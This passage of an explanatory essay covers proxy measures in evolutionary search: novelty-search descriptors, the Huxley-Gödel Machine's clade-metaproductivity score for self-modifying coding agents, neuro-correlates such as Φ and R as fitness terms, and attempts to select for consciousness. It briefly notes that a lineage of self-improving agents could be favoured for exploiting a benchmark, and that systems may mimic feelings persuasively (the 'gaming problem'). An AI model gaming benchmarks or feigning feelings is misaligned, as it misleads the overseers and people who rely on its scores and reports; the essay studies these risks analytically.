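Novelty search works poorly when it is too easy to be different. In the maze with two outer walls removed, robots could leave and wander an endless empty plain. Each new stopping place counted as novel, though reaching it took no navigational skill. Novelty search had a success rate of 5%, not significantly better than with the distance score. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) states that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

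Adding features to the descriptor does not necessarily slow novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, the descriptor grew to 400 numbers, but the search solved the enclosed maze about as fast as before. Extra features do harm when candidates can vary them without getting closer to solving the task. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), a group of robots had to keep itself charged. When the descriptor included the robots' average movement and their distance from the charging station, the search explored many combinations in which no robot survived. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) deals with the same problem by selecting for fitness as well as novelty.

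Novelty is therefore a proxy measure too, and Lehman and Stanley call it a proxy for stepping stones. The robots on the plain exploit it, much as falling towers exploit a score for speed. A creature thrown into the air by a simulator bug would also score well, at least the first time.

The choice of descriptor can determine whether a search succeeds. Lehman and Stanley tried using the fitness score as the descriptor, so robots counted as different only if they stopped at different distances from the goal. A robot in the dead end and one on the far side of the wall counted as the same if they were equally close. With this descriptor, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A coarse grid of 16 squares worked much better. It took about three times as many evaluations as the exact position, but robots that stopped far apart still counted as different.

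*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* explains that the experimenter needs to know which features of behaviour affect fitness, but not how they affect it, which is less than a tailored score requires. In the arena, she could choose returns to food as a feature without assuming that more returns are better. But if she chose the creature's final position instead, the search could not distinguish a network with memory from a wall-follower that stopped in the same place, and might discard the one she wants.

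She can't choose a descriptor just by checking which one produces more variety, because, as *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out, measuring variety also requires a descriptor.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Novelty search and MAP-Elites preserve intermediate forms without estimating which will produce useful descendants. The capacity to produce useful new variants is called evolvability. Doncieux and Laflaquière (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, write that estimating evolvability generally takes too much computation for use in selection. They find that novelty search favours it indirectly, by rewarding candidates that move around the behaviour space a lot.

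Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, try to estimate something close to evolvability directly. Their candidates are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. An agent reproduces by writing a modified version of its program, while the model stays the same. Earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), favoured parents that scored well on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks. That score may accurately measure how well an agent programs now, but a parent is useful to the search only if it has good descendants.

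An agent's clade is the agent together with all its descendants, a term the paper takes from the biologist Julian Huxley. Wang and colleagues define clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected performance of the agent that the search would finally choose from that clade. If the final choice depends on true performance, this is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where the maximum covers every agent a′ in the clade of a when the search ends, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value midway through a search. The estimate is the number of tests the whole clade has passed so far, divided by the number it has taken.

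Suppose agent X passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 5 and 4. Agent Y passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8. X has the higher score, but Y's clade passes 18 of 30 tests and X's passes 15, so the search is more likely to continue from Y. The search chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each agent from a distribution that narrows as results come in, then picks the agent with the highest draw. It also tests strong agents more often than weak ones, so their results weigh more in the clade's average and bring the estimate closer to the maximum in the definition.

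After the searches had finished, Wang and colleagues tested how well each method's guide predicted the best score among an agent's descendants by correlating the two. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, because the estimate would otherwise have included part of what it was meant to predict. The first figure in each table cell gives more weight to predictions based on more tests, and the second weights all predictions equally.

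| Guide | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (SICA) | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| Benchmark score (DGM) | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| Clade estimate | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

The benchmark scores only weakly predict how well an agent's descendants perform. The clade estimate does better in every column, though on SWE-bench Verified its unweighted lead over SICA is small. Part of the difference may come from noise. An agent that solves half of 60 tasks has a score with a standard error of about six percentage points, and this noise lowers the score's correlation with anything else. Pooling a clade's results reduces the noise, as Wang and colleagues point out. The search also gives more descendants to highly rated clades, and the best of many descendants tends to beat the best of a few. This could raise the correlation even if the estimate had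 no predictive value. A cleaner test would give every agent the same number of descendants.

The clade method also produced the best final agents. Each method had a budget of 800 tests and started from the same agent.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks (start 40%) | Polyglot (start 20.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

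The lead over DGM on the 60-task benchmark is only two tasks, 34 solved against 32, which could easily be chance. SICA ran into repeated errors on that benchmark after 360 tests. The reduction in computing is larger, at 517 processor-hours against DGM's 1,231, but some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the share solved from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. Much of the gain carried over, with the winner solving 40.1% of these tasks and its first ancestor 34.8%. A human-designed agent running on the same language model solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the winner.

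The second half of the machine's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected success. Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could reproduce its decisions, under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
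- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

In this setting the Gödel Machine chooses only between a parent and its newest child, and it cannot return to an agent outside the chosen clade. Each option's CMP is therefore the expected final result of choosing it, so the best decision is to pick the option with the higher CMP. The theorem applies to the true CMP and gives no guarantee for a search that uses the estimate. Real proofs and modifications also vary in the resources they need.

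Other researchers have already adopted CMP. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a self-improving system that uses it to choose which agents to test, so that useful changes get credit even if they don't raise the score immediately. But CMP adds up results on the same benchmark for an agent's descendants instead of for the agent alone. If a lineage kept getting better at exploiting the benchmark, its CMP would be high, and the search would favour it.

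## Measures of cognition as correlates and as selection criteria

Channon's evolved networks had too many connections for him to follow. Other researchers have kept theirs small enough to measure completely and have looked for signs of cognition in them using neuro-correlates, which are measures of a network's structure or information processing. Most experiments select on task performance and only record the neuro-correlates. An experimenter who wants to evolve a mind could also put a neuro-correlate into the fitness function, but candidates can then exploit it like any other proxy measure.

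### Looking for a mind in five neurons

In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin look for the simplest behaviour that calls for a mental explanation. A behaviour qualifies if the best explanation for it refers to representations, which are internal states that stand for something in the creature's world. They identify chemotaxis, the ability to steer by the concentration of a chemical, as a candidate.

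A worm with two well-separated sensors needs only a connection from each sensor to a steering muscle to turn towards the side with the stronger smell. A worm with one sensor gets the same reading whether the source is on its left or right, so it has to move and compare the present concentration with an earlier one. The roundworm *C. elegans* seems to have this problem too, since its two head sensors are too close together to pick up a useful difference.

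Mandik and colleagues evolved simulated worms with one sensor and a steering network of five neurons. Mutation could change only the strengths of the connections. The score was the distance a worm covered in its lifetime, and worms that found food lived longer. The experiment compared three steering networks, with four populations of each:

- a network with a sensor and feedback loops, which can preserve a trace of earlier readings
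- a network with a sensor but no loops
- a network with loops but no sensor

Only the worms with both a sensor and loops learned to find food. They swam up the gradient and stayed at the peak, as real worms do. Without loops, worms with a sensor did no better than blind ones.

Memory was not part of the score, but selection favoured it because a sensor was useless without it in this world. The blind worms also show how well a worm can do by swimming fast and bumping into food. The comparison isn't perfect, because removing the loops also left evolution with fewer connections to adjust. The researchers had also built the loops in by hand, so the experiment shows that evolution can use a memory, but not that it can produce one.

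Mandik and colleagues conclude that a representation must carry information about what it represents, and that it can do so only if the two share a structure. In a thermometer, for example, a taller column of mercury corresponds to a higher temperature. They argue that evolved creatures get this shared structure almost automatically. If one level of neural activity signals one concentration, a slightly higher level will probably signal a slightly higher concentration. If they are right, an experimenter can look for representations by measuring information alone. The argument is most convincing for neurons with graded activity, but most of the networks in the experiments below have nodes that are either on or off, and their codes don't need to preserve any order.

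### Representation (R)

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) defines a measure of how much a network represents about its world. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and two tosses have two. The information one thing carries about another is the number of bits by which knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

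A digital camera contains a great deal of information about its surroundings, but Marstaller and colleagues don't want to count this as representation, because the camera only stores what comes in through its sensor. They therefore count only information that goes beyond the current sensor readings:

R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M)

Here E is the state of the environment, M is the state of the network's internal and output nodes, and S is the state of its sensors. H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains when the sensor states are known, and H(E|S, M) is the uncertainty that remains when M is known as well.

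Suppose a block is to the left or right of a creature, and at each step the block either stays on that side or moves to the other. All four combinations of side and movement are equally likely. The creature's sensor shows which side the block is on now. One network, the copier, stores the current sensor reading in its internal node. Another, the recorder, stores the previous reading.

| Block now | What it just did | Sensor | Copier's node | Recorder's node |
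|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stayed | Left | Left | Left |
| Left | Moved | Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Moved | Right | Right | Left |
| Right | Stayed | Right | Right | Right |

The environment has 2 bits of uncertainty, and the sensor removes one of them. The remaining bit is whether the block has just moved. The copier's node provides no information about this, so its R is 0. The recorder's node provides the whole bit, because the block has moved if the previous side differs from the present one, so its R is 1 bit. If the measure weren't conditioned on S, it would be 1 bit for both nodes and couldn't distinguish memory from a copy of the current sensor input. If the recorder stored the right side only 90% of the time, its R would be 0.53 bits.

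R has two limitations as a measure of cognition. The recorder scores its full bit even if its motors ignore the node, so a high R doesn't show that the creature uses what it represents. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the environment. In the main experiment by Marstaller and colleagues, the world had 1,600 possible states, which they reduced to four yes-or-no features they considered important. If a network had represented something else, R would not have counted it.

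### Predictive information and integrated information (Φ)

Predictive information, I(S_t : A_{t+1}), is the information that a creature's sensors carry about what its motors do one step later. It is high for reflexes. For example, a creature that always steps towards the side where its sensor shows the block has 1 bit of predictive information if the block is equally often on either side. A creature that steps only when the block has just moved makes better use of its past, but its predictive information is 0 because its current sensor reading alone gives no clue to whether it will step.

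Integrated information, Φ, measures how far a network's processing exceeds that of its parts taken separately. Some researchers also propose it as a measure of consciousness. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, divide a network into parts and calculate

Σ H(part now | same part next) − H(whole now | whole next).

Each term is the uncertainty that remains about a present state when the next state is known. The difference is the information lost by looking at the parts one at a time.

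If two on/off nodes start in random states and each copies the other at every step, a node's next state gives no information about its own present state, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per node. The pair's next state completely reveals the pair's present state, which leaves no uncertainty. Φ is the nodes' total uncertainty minus the pair's, so here it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each node copies itself instead, its next state reveals its present state and Φ is 0. Both pairs preserve 2 bits from one step to the next, so a network can have perfect memory without any integration.

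A larger network can be divided in many ways, and Φ is the value for the weakest division, the one with the smallest difference after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. Ten nodes have 115,975 possible divisions, counting the undivided network, and 16 have about 10 billion. For the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, the number of divisions has 458 digits. Φ-atomic avoids the search by using only the division into single nodes, but Edlund and colleagues warn that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ. For example, adding one unconnected node to the pair that copy each other reduces the Φ of the whole network to 0, because separating that node cuts no connections, but Φ-atomic is still 2. Edlund and colleagues handle such cases by also measuring the main complex, the group of nodes within the network that has the highest Φ.

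### Experiments that only observed the measures

Marstaller and colleagues evolved networks to control a creature that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the creature had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle. Most sensor patterns could come from either size of block, so a network had to compare readings from at least two moments. The creature faced all 80 starting positions, and selection acted only on the number of correct catches and avoidances.

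Marstaller and colleagues evolved two types of network, with 200 runs of each. One was an ordinary artificial neural network whose wiring could evolve. The other was a Markov brain, a network of on/off nodes joined by logic gates, in which evolution sets both the wiring and the rule each gate follows. R rose with performance over the generations in both types. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R also tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across runs. For the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, though the best of them still got 77 of the 80 blocks right. The researchers suspect that the neural networks' fixed type of computation made it hard for them to store facts about the world. How well R indicated ability therefore depended on the type of network, even on the same task.

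Predictive information in the Markov brains rose at first and then fell as they improved, because their internal nodes took over more control. An experimenter who treated predictive information as a sign of cognition would have concluded that the later networks were getting worse.

Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains reached a perfect score. Marstaller and colleagues wrote out the complete logic of one but still found it hard to understand how that brain worked. Measuring R for each node and feature partly answered the question by showing that some nodes mainly represented one feature, such as the direction of the block, while others represented several. In most cases a feature was spread over more than one node.

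Edlund and colleagues used a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. Inside each doorway, a signal showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal disappeared as soon as the creature left the doorway, so the creature had to remember it. Each creature's network had six sensors, two motors and four internal nodes. Each of 64 populations evolved for 50,000 generations, with a new maze every 100 generations, and the researchers then scored the evolved networks on ten mazes not used during evolution. The best network reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a controller written by hand.

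| Measure | Rank correlation with performance across 64 runs |
|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.94 |
| Φ-atomic | 0.78 |
| Predictive information | 0.63 |
| Total information passed from one step to the next | 0.34 |

These correlations are high partly because the runs fell into two groups. Some scored above 70%, which required remembering the signal, and the rest scored below about 60%. A measure that separated the two groups but ordered the runs at random within each would have a rank correlation of at most about 0.75. The correlation for Φ-atomic could therefore reflect little more than whether a network had evolved one bit of memory. The correlation for the main complex is too high to be explained this way, so its Φ must also track differences within the groups.

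Predictive information did fairly well in the maze because current sensor readings are useful for much of the route. Edlund and colleagues point out that the measure would have to fail for a creature that navigated entirely from memory. They add that a brain that dreams without acting would have zero predictive information but could still have high Φ.

### Tasks that need more memory

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested whether harder environments lead to more integrated networks. The creatures had two sensors, two motors and at most four internal nodes, and again had to catch some blocks and avoid others. Each of the four tasks had 50 runs of 60,000 generations. The researchers used a later version of Φ, which is based on what the network's mechanisms can cause, so its values aren't comparable with those from the maze.

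| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Perfect networks at the end | Perfect networks with Φ = 0 | Average correlation of Φ with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 0 | – | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 0 | – | 0.50 |

In Task 1, a block of size 3 can activate both sensors at once, so a network can recognise it from a single reading and needs memory only for the direction. Task 4 requires readings from at least three earlier moments. As Albantakis and colleagues predicted, Φ was lowest in Task 1 and highest in Task 4, although the networks performed worse in Task 4. All eight networks that scored above 90% in Task 4 were integrated.

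These correlations are much lower than the 0.94 from the maze, partly because they measure something different. Edlund and colleagues compared the final networks of separate runs. Albantakis and colleagues correlated Φ with performance over time along each line of ancestors, then averaged the correlations. The second method is the relevant one for an experimenter who wants to use Φ to guide a search. In Task 1, Φ had a significant positive correlation with performance in only about a quarter of the runs.

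More than half of the perfect networks in Task 1 had no integration. They kept their memory in two nodes, each of which fed back to itself. In one run, a network became integrated and then lost its integration, and its performance jumped when the integration was lost. In another, integration appeared shortly before the jump to a perfect score. A fitness function that rewarded Φ would have favoured the second run over the first, although both ended with perfect networks.

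The small size of the networks may also explain some of the pressure towards integration. A network without feedback between its nodes can store a sequence of readings by passing them along a chain, but four nodes allow only a short chain. A larger network might solve Task 4 with a Φ of 0. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that even four nodes might be enough, though no such network evolved.

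One result does support rewarding integration. Across all generations, the perfect integrated networks in Task 1 showed 332 patterns of behaviour, while the perfect modular ones showed only 44. Integrated networks seem to have more variants that perform equally well, which gives a population more ways to change without losing fitness.

### Adding the measures to the fitness function

Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, added eight neuro-correlates to the score to help populations cross valleys in the fitness landscape. In the block-catching task, only about 10% of populations usually find a perfect solution, and most of the others get stuck at around 80% of the maximum. A mutation that improves a network's memory may not affect how well it catches blocks until other mutations make use of that memory. In a population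 of 100, a mutation with no effect on the score has about a 1% chance of spreading to every member. If selection is proportional to the score, a mutation that raises the score by 10% has roughly an 18% chance. Adding a neuro-correlate to the score is meant to give useful mutations this kind of advantage before they affect performance.

The score was

1.1^performance × (correlate / maximum + 1),

where the maximum is the highest value the correlate could have in theory. Each additional correct block multiplies the score by 1.1. The second factor ranges from 1 to 2, and doubling the score is worth about seven blocks. A network with the highest possible correlate and 73 correct blocks would therefore narrowly beat one with all 80 correct and a correlate of zero.

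Schossau and colleagues used Markov brains in two tasks. One was the block-catching task, with 80 trials. In the other, a network had to produce an unpredictable sequence of zeros and ones. It had no source of randomness, and its only input was a bit that switched between 0 and 1. Performance was the compressed length of the output after 500 steps. Psychologists give people a similar task to test memory and control of thought. Every condition had 128 runs of 10,000 generations, with populations of 100.

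| Correlate in the score | What it measures | Block-catching | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome length | Room for more logic gates | Helped | Helped |
| Sparseness | Share of possible connections that are absent | Helped | Hurt |
| Φ-atomic | Integration | Helped | Helped |
| Graph diameter | Longest of the shortest paths between nodes | Helped | Helped |
| R | Representation | Helped | Not applicable |
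| Density | Share of possible connections that are present | Hurt | Helped |
| Predictive information, sensors to sensors | How well sensor readings predict the next ones | Hurt | Hurt |
| Predictive information, sensors to motors | How well sensor readings predict the next action | Hurt | Hurt |

In block-catching, rewarding five of the eight correlates made populations improve faster and reach a higher average performance. Rewarding either kind of predictive information hurt performance. This fits the earlier finding that predictive information falls as Markov brains get better at this task. The task needs memory, and rewarding predictive information favors reflexes. The poor results with predictive information also show that the other measures didn't help simply because they added a second term to the score.

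It is less clear that the benefit came from cognition. The two most helpful additions in block-catching were genome length and sparseness, and neither measures how a network processes information. A genome can grow by copying stretches of itself, even if the copies do nothing. Under the formula, growing from the minimum of 2,000 entries to the maximum of 20,000 was worth about six blocks. Longer genomes probably helped by giving mutation more material.

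The comparison between correlates is also uneven, because dividing each by its theoretical maximum doesn't give them equal influence. A genome can reach its maximum length, but a network may never get near the maximum Φ-atomic. Selection then acts strongly on length and weakly on Φ-atomic, so a smaller benefit from Φ-atomic might only mean that it had less weight.

Density and sparseness are opposites, and each helped in one task and hurt in the other. An experimenter therefore has to know which one suits her task before she adds either, so she still needs some of the designer's theory that a general measure of cognition was supposed to replace.

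The paper's conclusions don't fully match these results. They list density among the measures that generally improve the search in both tasks, and they state that sparseness helps less than density. That is true for the random-number task, but in block-catching, sparseness was one of the two best additions, and density did worse than selection on performance alone. The conclusions also recommend density because it takes little computation, but these results make it a poor choice for evolving networks to catch blocks.

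### Selecting on a correlate alone

Schossau and colleagues also ran a control that scored candidates on one correlate and not on performance. If a correlate measured general cognitive ability, raising it should improve performance. The selected correlate rose in both tasks, but only selecting for Φ-atomic had a measurable effect on performance in the random-number task, and that effect was very small. The researchers suggest that integration requires information to flow through the network, and that when nothing directs the flow, the output looks slightly random.

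This result is not evidence about R, because a network that generates random numbers has no environment to represent. R can be tested only in the block-catching task. Schossau and colleagues plot performance in that task for the same control, but they discuss performance only in the random-number task.

In the control, selection on the correlate produced almost no correlated response in performance, to use the breeders' term. A correlation in networks evolved for performance is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the correlate becomes the target. Networks that do well in a demanding task may need integration, so integration and performance rise together under selection for the task. But many other networks are integrated and do nothing useful. The two nodes that copy each other, for example, have a Φ of 2 bits without any connection to a sensor or motor, and selection on Φ alone does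 not favor networks that act.

Selection on information alone may work better when a creature can raise the measure only by behaving in a certain way. Schossau and colleagues cite work by Ay and colleagues in which raising the predictive information between successive sensor readings helped produce meaningful behaviour. A robot that stands still in an unchanging room gets no predictive information because its readings never vary, and one that moves at random gets little because its readings are hard to predict. The measure therefore favours regular movement through a varied environment. This is useful for exploration, but in block-catching, rewarding the same measure made perfect networks harder to find. It is also much easier to produce some organised behaviour than the particular ability an experimenter wants.

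Kirkpatrick's (2021) dissertation, supervised by Hintze and Adami, reports both capabilities and limitations of adding R to the fitness function. It comes from the same research group as the earlier work on R, so it is not an independent replication. The dissertation also examines smearedness, a measure of how representations are distributed across a network. Kirkpatrick explores using MAP-Elites to find the best amount of smearedness, which avoids the 2015 formula's assumption that more of a correlate is always better.

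## Consciousness as the target of selection

Schossau and colleagues could tell that rewarding predictive information was a mistake because their networks got worse at catching blocks. An experimenter who wants to evolve consciousness, meaning subjective experience, has no comparable measure to check the score against, and Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, doubts that there will ever be a definitive test. In the invented population with 100 exploits, the score kept rising after the target property had collapsed. An experimenter selecting for consciousness would see only the rising score in such a case, and could also succeed without knowing it.

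Humans are the only case of consciousness that everybody accepts. In an essay on York University's news site YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch compare this to the search for life on other planets. Biologists know of only one origin of life, so they can't tell which of its features are essential. Similarly, a theory that separates conscious from unconscious processing in people can't show which of the differences are accidents of the human brain. Andrews and Birch hope to address this by studying octopuses, crabs and bees, which may have evolved feelings independently. For now, any score for consciousness in an evolved network relies on extrapolating from people to something very unlike them.

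### Φ as the score

Integrated information theory (IIT) defines a quantity, Φ, that a fitness function could select on. The theory bases its requirements for a conscious physical system on the properties of experience. For example, every experience is a unified whole, so the theory requires a system whose causal interactions don't split into independent parts. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a 2025 research proposal by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, describes the current version. A quantity called φs is used to find the set of units that is hardest to reduce to its parts, and Φ adds up the causal distinctions within that set and the relations between them. The theory identifies an experience with this causal structure, and the amount of consciousness with Φ.

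If that identity holds, Φ is the target property itself, and a candidate with a high Φ can't be exploiting the score. Otherwise, Φ is a proxy, and a candidate could score high without being conscious.

*A Hybrid Evolutionary Algorithm for Evolving a Conscious Machine* (Kanade, 2020) proposes evolving hardware circuits with a genetic algorithm, then applying IIT to the results to arrive at conscious ones. Kanade evaluates the results to validate the concept, but a run that produces circuits with a high Φ would show only that the search works. Whether the circuits are conscious depends on whether IIT is true, which more runs can't settle.

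Φ takes a lot of computation because a network can be divided in so many ways, and evolution requires computing it for every candidate. A population of 100 evolving for 10,000 generations needs a million evaluations, which at one minute each would take a single processor almost two years. As networks grow, computing Φ exactly soon takes far longer than a minute. The calculation starts from a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state, and a network of 20 on/off units has over a million states. Besides the divisions, a program has to search through possible states, subsets of units and levels of detail.

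Some measures take less computation than φs, but Marshall and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically validated them against it. They plan to test new approximations on networks small enough to compute φs exactly, then extrapolate the error to larger ones. That would help someone measuring a particular machine more than someone evolving networks, because selection favours networks whose φs the approximation overestimates.

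IIT claims that consciousness depends on physical causal structure and not on behaviour. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with a four-unit system and a simple 117-unit computer that simulates it exactly. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the four-unit system, but both go through the same sequence of states indefinitely. The four units form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers changed the four-unit system, its causal structure changed substantially, but the computer simulating it kept the same simple, fragmented structure.

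Under IIT, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, but most evolved networks exist only as software. The Φ values that Edlund and colleagues calculated for their maze creatures describe the wiring as if it had been built as a physical circuit. When such a network runs on an ordinary computer, the causal structure that counts is the computer's, which hardly depends on the program. Selecting for Φ in software therefore produces only designs. To get a conscious system by IIT's standards, the experimenter would have to build the winning network as a physical circuit, or evolve circuits on a chip from the start. Silicon itself is no obstacle. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, holds that an artificial brain with a causal structure like ours would be conscious as we are.

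Selecting on Φ would favour dense feedback without bottlenecks, whatever the network did with it. Some critics see this as a reason to reject the theory. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) cites a 2014 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called his counterexample "the unconscious expander". An expander is a network with few connections, arranged so that no large part is easy to cut off from the rest. This arrangement can give it a high Φ even if it does nothing anyone would call thinking.

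Another objection uses a pair of systems from Tononi and Koch, discussed in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Both systems do the same thing, but one has feedback and a Φ above zero, while the other has more components, no feedback, and a Φ of zero. All the evidence about human consciousness comes from what people do and report. Critics argue that if swapping one mechanism for the other leaves every response unchanged, the mechanism can't be necessary to explain that evidence. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies that we should choose between theories by how much of human consciousness each one explains.

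IIT has some success there. It predicted that consciousness needs both integration and a large repertoire of possible states. A clinical index based on this idea uses the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse to reliably distinguish conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. Marshall and colleagues regard this as strong support, though they mention that newer theories now claim to explain the same balance between integration and a large repertoire. The index doesn't calculate Φ, so it supports the general idea about brains much more than it supports what IIT implies about a circuit.

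### A checklist of indicators

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) derives fourteen indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness. Researchers can look for these properties in an AI system. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to a shared channel of limited capacity. Separate parts of the system compete to place information in this channel, which then broadcasts it to all of them. An indicator from higher-order theories is a mechanism that monitors the system's own perceptions.

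The list assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Butlin and colleagues adopt this view as a working hypothesis because it makes it possible to investigate whether a machine is conscious. The view is incompatible with IIT, so a network can meet every indicator and still not count as conscious under IIT.

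The latest version of the list is the journal article *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026). It recommends using the indicators to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026). A fitness function instead has to turn the list into a number, most obviously by counting the indicators a candidate meets. Four of the original indicators come from global workspace theory, four from higher-order theories, two from recurrent processing theory, and one each from predictive processing and attention schema theory. The last two concern agency and having a body. A network that meets all the workspace indicators therefore gets four points, while one that meets the attention schema indicator gets one. The difference reflects how finely each theory was divided into indicators, not how likely the theory is to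 be true.

Each indicator also needs an automatic test. Suppose the test for broadcasting is whether a change in one place affects every other part of the network within a few steps. A single on/off node connected to every other part would pass, although it broadcasts only one bit and nothing competes to control it. Selecting for the number of indicators satisfied would tend to produce the simplest structure that passes each test.

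A functionalist could reply that a minimal workspace is still a workspace. If the theory is right and the test is accurate, a minimal system that passes is conscious and has not gamed the test. Birch discusses such systems and reports that a team at the company Araya believes an existing AI architecture, the Perceiver, already contains a minimal workspace. He also mentions a proposal to ask, for any theory of consciousness, whether engineers could build a minimal system that meets its conditions. If they can, someone has to decide whether that system is conscious or the conditions are too easy to meet. Evolution could produce many such systems, though they might be more useful for testing theories than as a way to create minds.

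Other critics, the biological naturalists, reject the functionalist assumption and hold that consciousness requires a living substrate, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains. If they are right, no network in the population could be conscious. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether anyone is in a position to judge that a specific AI is conscious, even if functionalism allows it in principle. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* argues that a system could meet many indicators and still have no single subject of experience. These objections don't refute the list as a source of evidence, but each concerns a condition that a count of indicators can't detect.

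### Behaviour and the gaming problem

People attribute feelings to animals largely because of how the animals behave. Andrews and Birch list some accepted markers of pain, such as nursing wounds, giving up valued things to avoid a strong enough harm, and coming to prefer places where the animal received pain relief. An experimenter could score simulated creatures on these behaviours, or ask people to rate how much the creatures seem to feel.

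The gaming problem, as Andrews and Birch describe it, arises when a system without feelings uses human-generated data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if nobody intends to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face shows pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A pained face is good evidence of pain in a person, but this robot only converts pressure into a programmed expression. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, since their training text is full of descriptions of feelings that people found believable.

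Researchers studying pain in animals look for several markers because any one is weak evidence. Suppose a given marker appears in 80% of species that feel pain and 10% of species that don't. Someone with a 1% credence that a new species feels pain should raise it to about 7.5% after seeing one such marker and, if the markers are independent, to 84% after seeing three. But if an evolutionary algorithm rewards all three markers, and would produce them whether or not its networks could feel anything, then seeing them should leave a 1% credence that the networks feel pain unchanged. Adding a fourth marker to the score doesn't help, because selection will produce that one too.

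The gaming problem doesn't always arise for evolved agents. Birch imagines virtual agents about as complex as fruit flies, with around 100,000 neurons, evolving in a realistic world for thousands of generations. If they began to tend their wounds and avoid places where they had been hurt, he would take it seriously as a sign of feeling. The agents have never interacted with a real insect, so they can't be mimicking one. But this argument works only if these behaviors appear unprompted. If the experimenter rewards wound-tending, her idea of what pain looks like determines which agents reproduce. Birch's gaming problem covers this case too, since it includes designers who know the criteria as well as systems that learn them.

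Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar distinction in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that we should assume behaviourally sophisticated aliens are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious, but that this default doesn't apply to machines designed to mimic the outward features associated with consciousness. Either argument could apply to evolved creatures, depending on what the fitness function rewarded.

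Schneider and Turner's artificial consciousness test, which Birch examines, involves asking a machine about ghosts, body swaps and life after death, on the theory that a conscious being finds these ideas easy to grasp. The machine must not have learned about them from people, or its answers would be unreliable evidence. Birch objects that cutting a language model off from human text would destroy its abilities. Evolved networks avoid this problem because they can start without human data, though they would need to evolve a language. Using the test as the fitness function would make it unreliable, since every round of selection gives the population some information about which answers people accept.

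An experimenter who selects for pain behaviour might succeed in evolving pain, even though the behaviour would give her no reason to believe she had. Feeling pain might be the easiest way to produce the whole range of pain behaviour, and rewarding the behaviour could then produce the feeling. Birch raises a similar possibility for language models, which might imitate the outputs of a human brain most efficiently by recreating some of its processes.

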